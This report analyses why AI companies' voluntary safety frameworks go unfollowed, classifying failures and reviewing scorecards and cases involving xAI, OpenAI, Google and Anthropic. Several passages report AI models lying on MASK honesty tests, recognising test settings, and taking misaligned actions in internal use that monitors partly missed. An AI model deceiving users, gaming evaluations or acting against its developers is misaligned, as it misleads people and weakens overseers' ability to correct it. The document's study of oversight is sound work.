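# Why voluntary AI safety frameworks go unfollowed: missing rules or ignored ones

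## What does it mean for a safety framework to go unfollowed?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an organisation states which risks from artificial intelligence it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), and most such efforts to manage risk remain voluntary. The company writes the rules, applies them to its own products and usually judges whether it has kept them. When something goes wrong, critics tend to say that the company did not follow its framework. That can describe a company that ignored a clear rule, never had a rule for the situation, deleted the rule beforehand, or did everything it promised to no effect.

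### What a framework contains

The central part of a framework is an if-then rule: if a test shows that a model has capability X, the company applies safeguard Y or does not release the model. X might be the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Y might be a filter that blocks requests on the subject, together with stronger protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with a copy can run). In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it would not release a model that scored above "Medium" on its own risk scale until safeguards had brought the score back to Medium. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, compares several companies' policies and finds much the same parts in each: capability thresholds, tests to see whether a model is near them, security for the weights, safeguards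 on use, and conditions for halting development or release.

The simple form leaves someone to choose the test, the result that counts as having the capability, and the standard that a safeguard must meet. Companies often leave these open or keep them private, so an outsider can know that a threshold exists without knowing what would meet it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), OpenAI described its thresholds in qualitative terms, while Anthropic shared its list of worrying chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities only with selected organisations.

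### Who promised what, and who could enforce it

The first large set of promises came in July 2023, when seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

- have insiders and outside experts attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
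- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help users recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot do;
- give priority to research on harms to society;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Nobody had the job of enforcing the commitments. The administration called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The Associated Press report *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (O'Brien and Miller, 2023), published on the day of the announcement, noted the lack of detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The nearest thing to an enforcer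 was the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, which can act against companies that deceive the public. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) described the agency as active in rulemaking and enforcement at the time, but a power to punish deception is much narrower than a power to check whether a company tested its model.

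In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, the Gulf and East Asia agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and explain how the company chose them. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The companies also promised to adhere to their frameworks, assign staff and resources to them, and report on them publicly, with exceptions for sensitive information. Two details matter for diagnosing failures: companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons, and it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

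Under the Seoul text, governments advise and receive information but have no power to penalise anyone. For its article *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

The main company frameworks go by different names. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI has a Risk Management Framework, Google a Frontier Safety Framework and OpenAI a Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) dates the Preparedness Framework to December 2023. When each framework was published, only the company that wrote it could enforce it. Legislators have since changed this in part. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most capable models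 to publish a framework and follow it, New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027, and signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice accept similar duties. Gallagher argues in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the watchdog group the Midas Project, that these laws add penalties but still leave companies to decide the substance of the rules and to check whether they followed them.

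### Five kinds of failure

Six questions, asked in order, sort the failures into five kinds. The first "no" gives the diagnosis.

| Question | Diagnosis if the answer is no | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a rule? | Missing rule | The organisation had no rule on the matter |
| Did it cover this case? | Missing rule | A rule existed nearby, but its scope plainly left this case out |
| Was its wording clear? | Disputed rule | The wording or scope leaves it open whether the conduct broke the rule |
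| Was it still in force? | Rewritten rule | The organisation weakened or removed the rule before it could bind |
| Did the organisation follow it? | Broken rule (non-compliance) | A rule in force covered the conduct, and the organisation did not follow it |
| Did following it help? | Ineffective rule | The organisation followed the rule and did not get the safety it was meant to produce |

The question of coverage is easy to skip, and the White House commitments show what it can do. In July 2023 the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 among the examples. When eight more companies signed that September, the administration changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*,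 set the two versions side by side. Imagine a company whose new model beats its previous one but falls short of GPT-4, and which releases that model without red-teaming. Under the September text it has broken a rule. Under the July text it never had one. (The July wording also raises a question of clarity, since "current" could mean current at signing or current at each release. On the second reading, a company that always trails the leader slightly would never owe anything.)

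Checking whether careful readers agree is a partial test of a framework's clarity. Wang and colleagues judged 16 companies against the eight White House commitments. The original text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so the team first had to turn the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two of the researchers then independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%). The team named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. For example, one commitment includes the phrase "protecting children", which could mean stopping a model from generating abuse material or watching how young children use a chatbot.

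A disputed rule is hard to classify because it tends to end up counted as either missing or ignored. The company says the rule did not apply, which would mean the framework had no rule for the case, while critics say it applied and the company broke it. The classification depends on who has the authority to interpret the text, and Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released.

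The questions also differ in the evidence they need. Anyone with dated copies of a framework can usually answer the first four, at least where the company has published its thresholds. Checking whether the company followed the rule requires test records, launch approvals and security logs, which outsiders rarely see. They mostly get self-attestation instead, the company's own statement that it complied. Judging whether the rule helped is harder still, because it requires some idea of what would have happened without it.

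### One release, six versions

Larkfield, an invented company, has a safety framework that applies to any new model that completes more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Larkfield may not release such a model to the public until a filter blocks requests for help with break-ins. In March, a new model completes 35% of the tasks. The filter is not ready, the sales team has promised customers a date, and Larkfield releases the model anyway. In April, a criminal uses it to break into a hospital's network. Larkfield had a clear rule in force that covered this case and did not follow it.

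Now change one fact at a time and leave the rest of the story alone.

Suppose the framework dealt only with biological weapons. A rule about hacking would then be missing, so Larkfield would break no promise by making the same release, even with the same result.

Suppose instead that Larkfield supplied the model only to forty business customers under contract, and the criminal worked for one of them. The rule covers only release to the public, so this is again a missing rule, although a hasty reader would call the release a breach because the framework has a page on hacking.

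Or suppose the March model was a retrained version of one Larkfield had sold since the autumn. Larkfield calls it an update, but its critics answer that a retrained model is a new model. The rule is disputed because the framework does not define what counts as a new model.

Suppose that Larkfield had raised the threshold from 20% to 50% in February. A score of 35% would then trigger nothing, and Larkfield would have complied with its framework as it stood in March, so this would be a case of a rewritten rule. If Larkfield had raised the threshold in May, after the break-in, the case would again count as a broken rule, because the version that matters is the one in force on the day of the release.

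Finally, suppose the filter was ready and Larkfield switched it on, but the criminal got round it by splitting his request into a dozen innocent-looking questions. Larkfield kept its promise, yet the rule was ineffective because the hospital was no safer.

These versions look much alike from the outside, but they need different fixes. The Larkfield that skipped its filter to meet a sales date needs someone with the power to stop the launch, because it could skip a second rule about filters for the same reason. If the framework has no rule on hacking, an auditor could honestly report full compliance. Similarly, Gallagher argues that a company that writes itself an easy standard will probably pass an audit against it. A Larkfield that rewrites its rules needs some limit on how it may amend them, and one whose filter fails needs a better filter.

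Real cases can fit more than one category. A company may raise a threshold because it has already seen the test result, or ignore a rule that was vague to begin with. In such cases, the sorting identifies only the first failure in the sequence, and there may be later ones.

### Gaps between policy and practice

Sociologists were studying organisations that do not follow their own documents long before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many rules, departments and programmes because the surrounding society regards them as proper. Adoption brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the rules help the work. Strict application would often get in the way of the work, since general rules fit particular cases badly and cost money to apply. So organisations "decouple" the rules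 from the work by keeping the formal rules without making practice conform to them. They state goals vaguely, make inspection ceremonial and leave the work to professionals whom managers do not watch closely.

Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to minimise inspection by both their own managers and outsiders. They also expected outsiders to accept this, as when accrediting agencies and boards of trustees take credentials at face value. The tendency should be strongest where results are hard to appraise, as in schools and research and development units. An AI laboratory fits that description fairly well. Their argument is theoretical, though, and leaves its propositions for others to test. It also does not depend on bad faith, since in their account people inside a decoupled organisation often work hard to get good results.

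A broken rule is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone decided to break it. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressure let practice drift from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded locally, without coordination across the firm, the gap could be intentional or could arise without anyone intending it.

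In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, Bromley and Powell (2012) argued that the usual focus on gaps between policy and practice had obscured a more common and more consequential problem. They called it means–ends decoupling, in which an organisation does what its policy prescribes but the activity has little connection with the policy's purpose. They wrote that such organisations become more complex internally, constantly reform themselves and often divert resources from their core goals. Larkfield would have this problem if its filter were useless, whereas having no filter at all would be a gap between policy and practice.

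Neither concept covers a missing rule, and a rewritten rule can mislead anyone who measures only the gap between policy and practice. Larkfield closed that gap in February by lowering its policy to match its practice, which counts as an improvement if only compliance is measured.

Closing one of the two gaps can also widen the other. Wijen (2014) developed this argument in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, using voluntary sustainability standards such as labels for timber and fish. It applies to fields where observers struggle to see what firms do, what causes what, and what results follow. Designers of standards in these fields secure compliance by using concrete, uniform rules and strong incentives. But uniform rules suit complicated and varied situations badly, so a designer who fixes non-compliance this way may widen the distance between the rules and their purpose.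 Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the studies he reviews disagree on whether sustainability standards work at all, so applying it to AI is a conjecture, though a plausible one. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, so a company could run every test in its framework on schedule and still miss the capability that the tests were meant to find.

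## How well do AI companies score against their published commitments?

Outsiders can consult three main sets of scores. Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had done what they promised the White House. The research organisation SaferAI graded the text of the companies' frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade the companies as a whole. None of the scorers could inspect internal company records, so the scores are much better evidence of the companies' rules and publications than of their behaviour.

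### Public evidence on the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their 30 indicators directly from the eight commitments, with two to seven indicators for each. For each indicator, a company earned one point if its own public documents gave enough evidence that it had done what the indicator described, and zero otherwise. Its score is its total points divided by 30, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts for more than three times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has two. The team used only what companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and news reports, partly so that companies would control their own scores.

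One indicator concerns the promise to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it. To earn the point, a company had to describe access controls on the weights specifically, and controls on data or code did not count. Four companies show how this worked:

- OpenAI had described an internal service that manages access to sensitive resources, including weights, and got the point.
- Anthropic's policy discussed access-management tools but did not tie them to the weights, so Anthropic got zero.
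- Amazon got zero because the team found nothing relevant.
- Palantir, a data-analysis company that as far as the team knew does not develop frontier models, got the point by default.

A company scores zero for a safeguard that it lacks, doesn't disclose, or describes in slightly the wrong terms, so this result doesn't show that Anthropic lets its whole staff copy the weights.

Companies scored 52% on average according to the abstract of the published paper by Wang and colleagues, and 53.3% according to the longer version. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed the commitments a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13%.

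Companies scored worst on the security of model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, but the detailed results give 22.9%. Palantir probably explains the difference. The average is 17% if Palantir is counted as zero and 22.9% if it gets full marks by default, which leaves ten companies at zero. Either way, only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points for what they had disclosed about protecting their weights, and none earned all three.

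Default points also raise some of the higher scores. The average for watermarking and other ways of marking AI-generated content was 92%, but half the companies got their points by default because they made no audio or image models. Four of Anthropic's 24 points came this way. Among the eight companies that made such models, the average was 84%, still the highest for any commitment.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other companies. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, because forum membership was the main evidence for two indicators on sharing information, together worth about seven percentage points. Most of the gap remains unexplained. Wang and colleagues noticed a similar gap between the first companies to sign and the later ones, and suspected that the commitments better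 suited the first group's existing practices. If so, a high score may partly reflect what a company would have done without the commitments.

### Is a zero a broken promise?

A low score usually doesn't mean that a company broke its commitments, or at least cannot establish that it did, because only the public-reporting commitment required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept its commitment to protect its model weights without disclosing how it did so. Publishing the details might even help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure seems possible without revealing much about the defences.

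Public reporting is different because the companies promised to publish. Only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing evaluations of severe risks, such as help with weapons or threats to children. The other 11 scored zero, which here is much closer to evidence of non-compliance. A company could still reply that it owed no report because none of its releases fell within the scope of the commitments.

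A point does not prove good conduct. The commitment to protect children did not define what would be enough, so the team gave credit for any constructive step. Meta got the point for working with two child-protection organisations, even though the team noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Companies sometimes claimed more credit than the team gave them. Salesforce credited itself with rewarding outsiders for finding flaws, but its programme did not specify that it covered Salesforce's AI systems, so it received no credit. Meta counted publicly releasing information about its models as sharing information with companies and governments, but the team required sharing beyond what was already public. Both disagreements are about what the commitments required, so they are disputed rules in the sense used above. Companies that assess their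 own compliance can settle such disputes in their own favour.

### What the frameworks leave out

Companies also write their own safety frameworks, separate from the commitments that the White House negotiated. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: finding risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, applying safeguards, and governance (who decides and who checks). A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% on each criterion. Discretionary language such as "we may consider" earned less than a firm commitment.

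Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and G42, an Emirati company, with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest with 8%. A company that copied the best provision in any rival's framework on every criterion would score 54%.

One criterion asks for a policy of halting development when safeguards fall short. Four companies shared the top score of 50%. OpenAI committed to halting further development at its critical thresholds but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Because xAI said only that it "may" do this, it is hard to see how it could break the promise, and 50% seems generous. The team acknowledges that reasonable evaluators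 might disagree about such scores, and it published its reasoning for all 780 scores it gave.

Some provisions were missing almost everywhere:

- No company scored above 10% for a process to discover kinds of risk that were not already on its list.
- No company stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say what chance of it would be tolerable.
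- No company scored above 10% for a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum rate at which users get round a filter.
- All 12 scored zero for a promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.
- Seven scored zero on internal audit, and eight had no executive in charge of risk.

Most of these are missing rules, but vague thresholds are a slightly different problem. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds on capabilities, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". A company with such a threshold has a rule, but its critics will struggle to show that a particular model exceeded the threshold. The same difficulty affects legal enforcement. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework,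 but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation.

There are reasonable objections to such a demanding benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power had decades to learn from accidents, and the team itself calls its criteria aspirational. A company may also have careful internal procedures that its framework omits. The team replies that its criteria cover things a company ought to document publicly, so a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This reply is fair if frameworks are supposed to let outsiders hold companies to account, but weaker if they are mainly working documents for staff, which the team suggests might be a better way to understand the current ones.

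A company can also score well with a weak rule, because the ratings measure whether a rule exists, regardless of its quality. The imaginary Larkfield could raise its hacking threshold from 20% to 50% and keep the same score, because it would still have a clear number. It could also ignore the threshold without losing points, because the team assumed that companies would honor every commitment.

### Grades for the companies as a whole

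The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades AI companies on more than their documents. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, designed the index to put reputational pressure on companies. For the July 2026 edition, it gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June and an optional survey of the companies. Seven reviewers, most of them professors, then graded each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

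Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. On safety frameworks alone, grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which covers preparation for AI that could escape human control or threaten humanity's survival. No company scored above a D+ in that area.

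Readers cannot trace a C+ to particular evidence, as they can with the other two sets of scores, because the Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. The written findings are more useful for diagnosis. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger points, and some had made pausing depend on what competitors did. The reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A compliance check would miss these changes because the companies rewrote the rules.

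The grades barely reflect these retreats either. All four companies that retreated from their pledges scored slightly higher in the 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* than in the July 2025 edition. On a scale where a C is worth 2 and a B is worth 3, Anthropic rose from 2.64 to 2.66, OpenAI from 2.10 to 2.28, Google DeepMind from 1.76 to 2.01 and Meta from 1.06 to 1.32. Comparisons between editions are rough, but a plausible explanation is that a company can publish a fuller framework, test more widely and disclose more while removing the one sentence that would have obliged it to stop.

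The Future of Life Institute recommended that DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral and Z.ai, which are at the bottom of the table, publish full safety frameworks. Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) broke a promise they had made at the Seoul summit to publish one, and Stelling and colleagues list both among six signatories that had not done so. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so in their case the rule is missing.

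The index also contains some evidence about conduct. For example, the institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but found that Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. Meyer and Rowan described this kind of gap between policy and practice. Outsiders could see it in this case because the enforcement was public, but they probably wouldn't see a skipped safety test.

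### Comparing the scores

Nine companies appear in at least two of the three exercises.

| Company | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues, evidence to end of 2024) | Text of framework (Stelling and colleagues, 2025) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
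| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | not graded |
| xAI | did not sign | 16% | F |

OpenAI's 83% measures disclosure about the White House commitments, and its 33% measures the wording of its Preparedness Framework. Neither team checked whether OpenAI had followed that framework, so the scores don't show that the company keeps its promises but makes weak ones. The order of the companies is fairly similar in each column. The same few companies may really be more careful, or they may just employ more people to write policies and reports, which would help in all three exercises.

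An outside audit could settle some of this, but few companies have promised one. Among the 12 frameworks that SaferAI graded, those of G42 and Anthropic made the clearest commitments to outside checks on compliance. G42 promised annual external audits of whether it had followed its framework. Anthropic promised a third-party review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that Anthropic ran a required test and wrote the required report without assessing whether the test was any good. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security controls and safeguards, but no audit of whether it had followed the framework as a whole. A high mark for these promises does not show that any audit took place.

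The three sets of scores therefore support different diagnoses:

| Scores | Content of rules | Disclosure | Conduct | What a low score suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Not graded, though vague wording made scoring harder | Main subject | Only where publication was itself the promise | The company published too little evidence; the safeguard may or may not exist |
| Stelling and colleagues | Main subject | Only as a promise to disclose | Not graded | A rule is missing or too vague to enforce |
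| Future of Life Institute | One of six areas | Graded, with help from a company survey | Graded where it left a public trace | Any of the five kinds of failure; the written findings are needed to tell which |

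## When an AI company departed from its framework, was a rule missing, broken or rewritten?

Scores that cover a dozen companies rarely show whether a particular company kept a particular promise. Five episodes between August 2025 and September 2026 come closer to showing this, because readers can compare a rule's text with something the company did. The Midas Project, an advocacy group, publicised the first four, and the companies' own documents support its account more fully in some cases than in others.

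### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

xAI, which makes the Grok models, began with a framework that bound it to very little. In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft that would apply only to future models "not currently in development", and said it planned to update the draft within three months. The update took six. In the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) issued on 20 August, the limit on the risk of losing control of a model came down to one number. xAI's condition for deployment was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

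MASK is a public set of test questions. The tester asks a model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then asks again in a setting that gives it a reason to lie. If the second answer contradicts the first, the tester counts it as a lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), a post from the AI Lab Watch blog, includes an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at San Diego Zoo and a potential tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

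xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report on a model for writing software, came out six days after the framework. It reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, but xAI released the model anyway.

Gallagher summarises xAI's justification as a claim that the limit did not apply to a coding model. xAI's actual defence was a little different, and weaker. It did not mention the limit. xAI said it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant, so the results "do not currently pose serious concerns". It also suggested that its safety training might have raised the score by teaching the model to answer every question that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. But earlier in the same document, xAI said it had run most of its usual tests on the model because customers could use it for general chat, which makes it hard to argue that the honesty test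 was out of scope.

The AI Lab Watch post replied that the limit applied regardless of a model's abilities or intended use. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on a user's behalf than in one that only talks. That is plausible, but xAI ran MASK without the software that lets the model edit files and run programs, so the 71.9% result is poor evidence of how often the model deceives people while coding.

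xAI had a better defence available and did not use it. At the end of the August framework, in a passage on deployment decisions, it wrote that for some types of release the expected benefits "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". A coding model might be such a release. But xAI's own example was a model with dangerous hacking abilities that goes only to trusted parties, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 was available to end users through xAI's partners, and the model card contains no weighing of benefits against risks. If xAI could rely on this exception without invoking it, the 50% limit would never have bound the company to anything.

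The dates are also a weak defense for xAI. xAI said in its launch announcement that it had quietly released the model under the codename "sonic" the week before, so some people may already have been using it when the framework appeared. But the condition was about "maintaining" a rate below half, and xAI kept offering the model afterwards. xAI broke its rule, and this is the clearest of the five cases.

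xAI (2025) later repeated the limit word for word in the framework it published at the end of December, which it said complied with California's SB 53. It could have added an exception for coding models then but didn't, so it is hard to believe that xAI had never meant the limit to cover them.

xAI's framework also did not specify whether its limit applied when a model reasoned before answering or when it did not. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists another xAI model's dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) shows that by April 2026 the company was using a modified version of MASK, so it was unclear whether the old limit applied to the new scores. In June, xAI (2026) issued a framework that does not mention MASK or set a numerical limit on dishonesty. The company now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks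 "acceptable" on the evidence as a whole, so a score of 71.9% would not by itself break the promise.

Obeying the original limit might not have made anyone much safer. The AI Lab Watch post argues that a model's tendency to lie when instructed to has little to do with whether it secretly pursues its own aims, and that a capable model may recognise that it is being tested and behave accordingly. The limit was also laxer than it sounds, because refusals and evasive answers don't count as lies. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63% of the questions and answered honestly on only 14%. These are good reasons to want a different rule, but they don't excuse xAI, which chose this one and broke it within days.

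### OpenAI's safeguards for a model that might be good at hacking

OpenAI's case depends on whether its framework contains a particular condition, which is unclear. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse, which stop customers from attacking others with the model, before it releases the model to outsiders. It must have safeguards against misalignment, which stop the model itself from acting against its developer's intentions, perhaps by sabotaging research, for "large-scale internal deployment", which in practice means heavy use by its own staff.

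GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable but could not rule it out, so it put misuse safeguards in place as a precaution. For misalignment, it had a system that reviewed its staff's use of the model afterward. OpenAI conceded that this monitoring did not prevent harm "in the way that would be adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document that sets out its safeguards and the evidence that they work.

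In a note in the same system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this.

Nolan (2026) reported the objections in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project, which also alleged a breach of state law, argued that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. It added that OpenAI could not show the model lacked autonomy, because the model's less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks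 unaided.

The framework's wording partly supports each side. In its table of safeguards, the entry for internal use has no condition. The words "in conjunction with" and the reference to long-range autonomy appear in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the risk. OpenAI can fairly say that the two columns should be read together. It explains elsewhere in the framework that it chooses safeguards by working out how a particular deployment could lead to harm, and a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer ways to sabotage its developer.

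But the framework already has a place for this argument. In a separate table, OpenAI wrote that High ability in any of the areas it tracks would require a report on misalignment safeguards, and it listed lack of autonomy among the claims that could support such a report. On this reading, OpenAI had to write a report, and could have argued in it that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous. The wording is loose, though, because the requirement appears in a column headed "Potential response". If the requirement is firm, it would also have applied to the earlier models that OpenAI treated as High in biology.

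A report would have needed evidence about the model's autonomy, and that evidence was mixed. In *Model Evaluation*, a test by the security firm Irregular, GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and kept losing track of what it was doing between stages. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cybersecurity tasks over tens of hours. The center's experts were using the model to look for flaws in software, so they may have been directing it, and OpenAI doesn't count directed work as autonomous. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that proxy tests and the company's own experts had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI admitted that it had no robust way to measure such autonomy.

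OpenAI therefore treated two uncertainties in opposite ways. It assumed that the model had High hacking ability because it could not rule that out, but it proceeded as if the model lacked autonomy even though it could not reliably measure it. The second assumption may have been correct, but it was less cautious and spared OpenAI a requirement that it was not ready to meet.

The meaning of this rule is disputed. The critics' reading fits the text better, and if it is right, OpenAI's conduct is hardly in dispute, because the company has already said that its monitoring fell short of the standard. But OpenAI both wrote the text and interprets it. For example, when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of OpenAI's own leaders, makes the final decision.

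The safeguards at issue turned out to matter. In a July 2026 post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI described building a new monitoring system after a model took misaligned actions in internal use. OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards on. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated those they missed as low in severity. This counts against treating misalignment safeguards for internal use as a formality, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was dangerous in February.

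### Google's updated Deep Think

The dispute over Google began on 12 February 2026, a week after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its Frontier Safety Framework, as Gallagher quotes it, Google promises evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

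The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think was running on the existing Gemini 3 Pro model, so the existing evaluations applied. When questioned further, Google said it had carried out additional safety evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on a new model, in which case people used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the older model's evaluations.

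Both sides argued about whether this was a new model, but the clause also applies to updates. A material gain in performance would therefore have called for evaluations even if Google was right that the underlying model was the same. It is harder to say what counts as material, because the clause gives no figure. ARC-AGI-2 scores are only rough evidence, since a model can become much better at puzzles without becoming much more useful to someone who wants to build a weapon. It would also be fairer to compare the new Deep Think with its previous version than with the standard model. Still, a score that more than doubles is hard to call immaterial, and a company would need an evaluation to find out whether the danger had grown too.

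Evaluating a model is also separate from publishing the results. The words Gallagher quotes commit Google to running evaluations, and Google says it ran some. If it ran them before the launch, and they covered the severe risks in its framework, it may have kept this promise in full. The critics' remaining complaint would be that nobody outside Google could see the results when the upgraded mode went on sale, which is a complaint about a missing rule. The Seoul commitments covered public reporting only in general terms, and a company can meet that commitment by reporting weeks after a release.

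Whether Google owed new evaluations is disputed, but a rule on when to publish them was probably missing. Google knows which version of the model was running on 12 February and when the additional evaluations were done, and those facts would settle most of the question. The public account of the exchange comes from Gallagher, who was writing for the organisation that made the complaint. That is a reason for some caution about her inference, but not about Google's replies.

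### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic rewrote its rule and announced the change itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023. Under the old wording, as Futurism summarises it, Anthropic would stop training a model and refuse to deploy it if the company could not guarantee safeguards that met its internal standards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's duty to pause now depends on how fast other companies are moving as well as on its own safeguards, and Anthropic does not control their pace and must estimate it.

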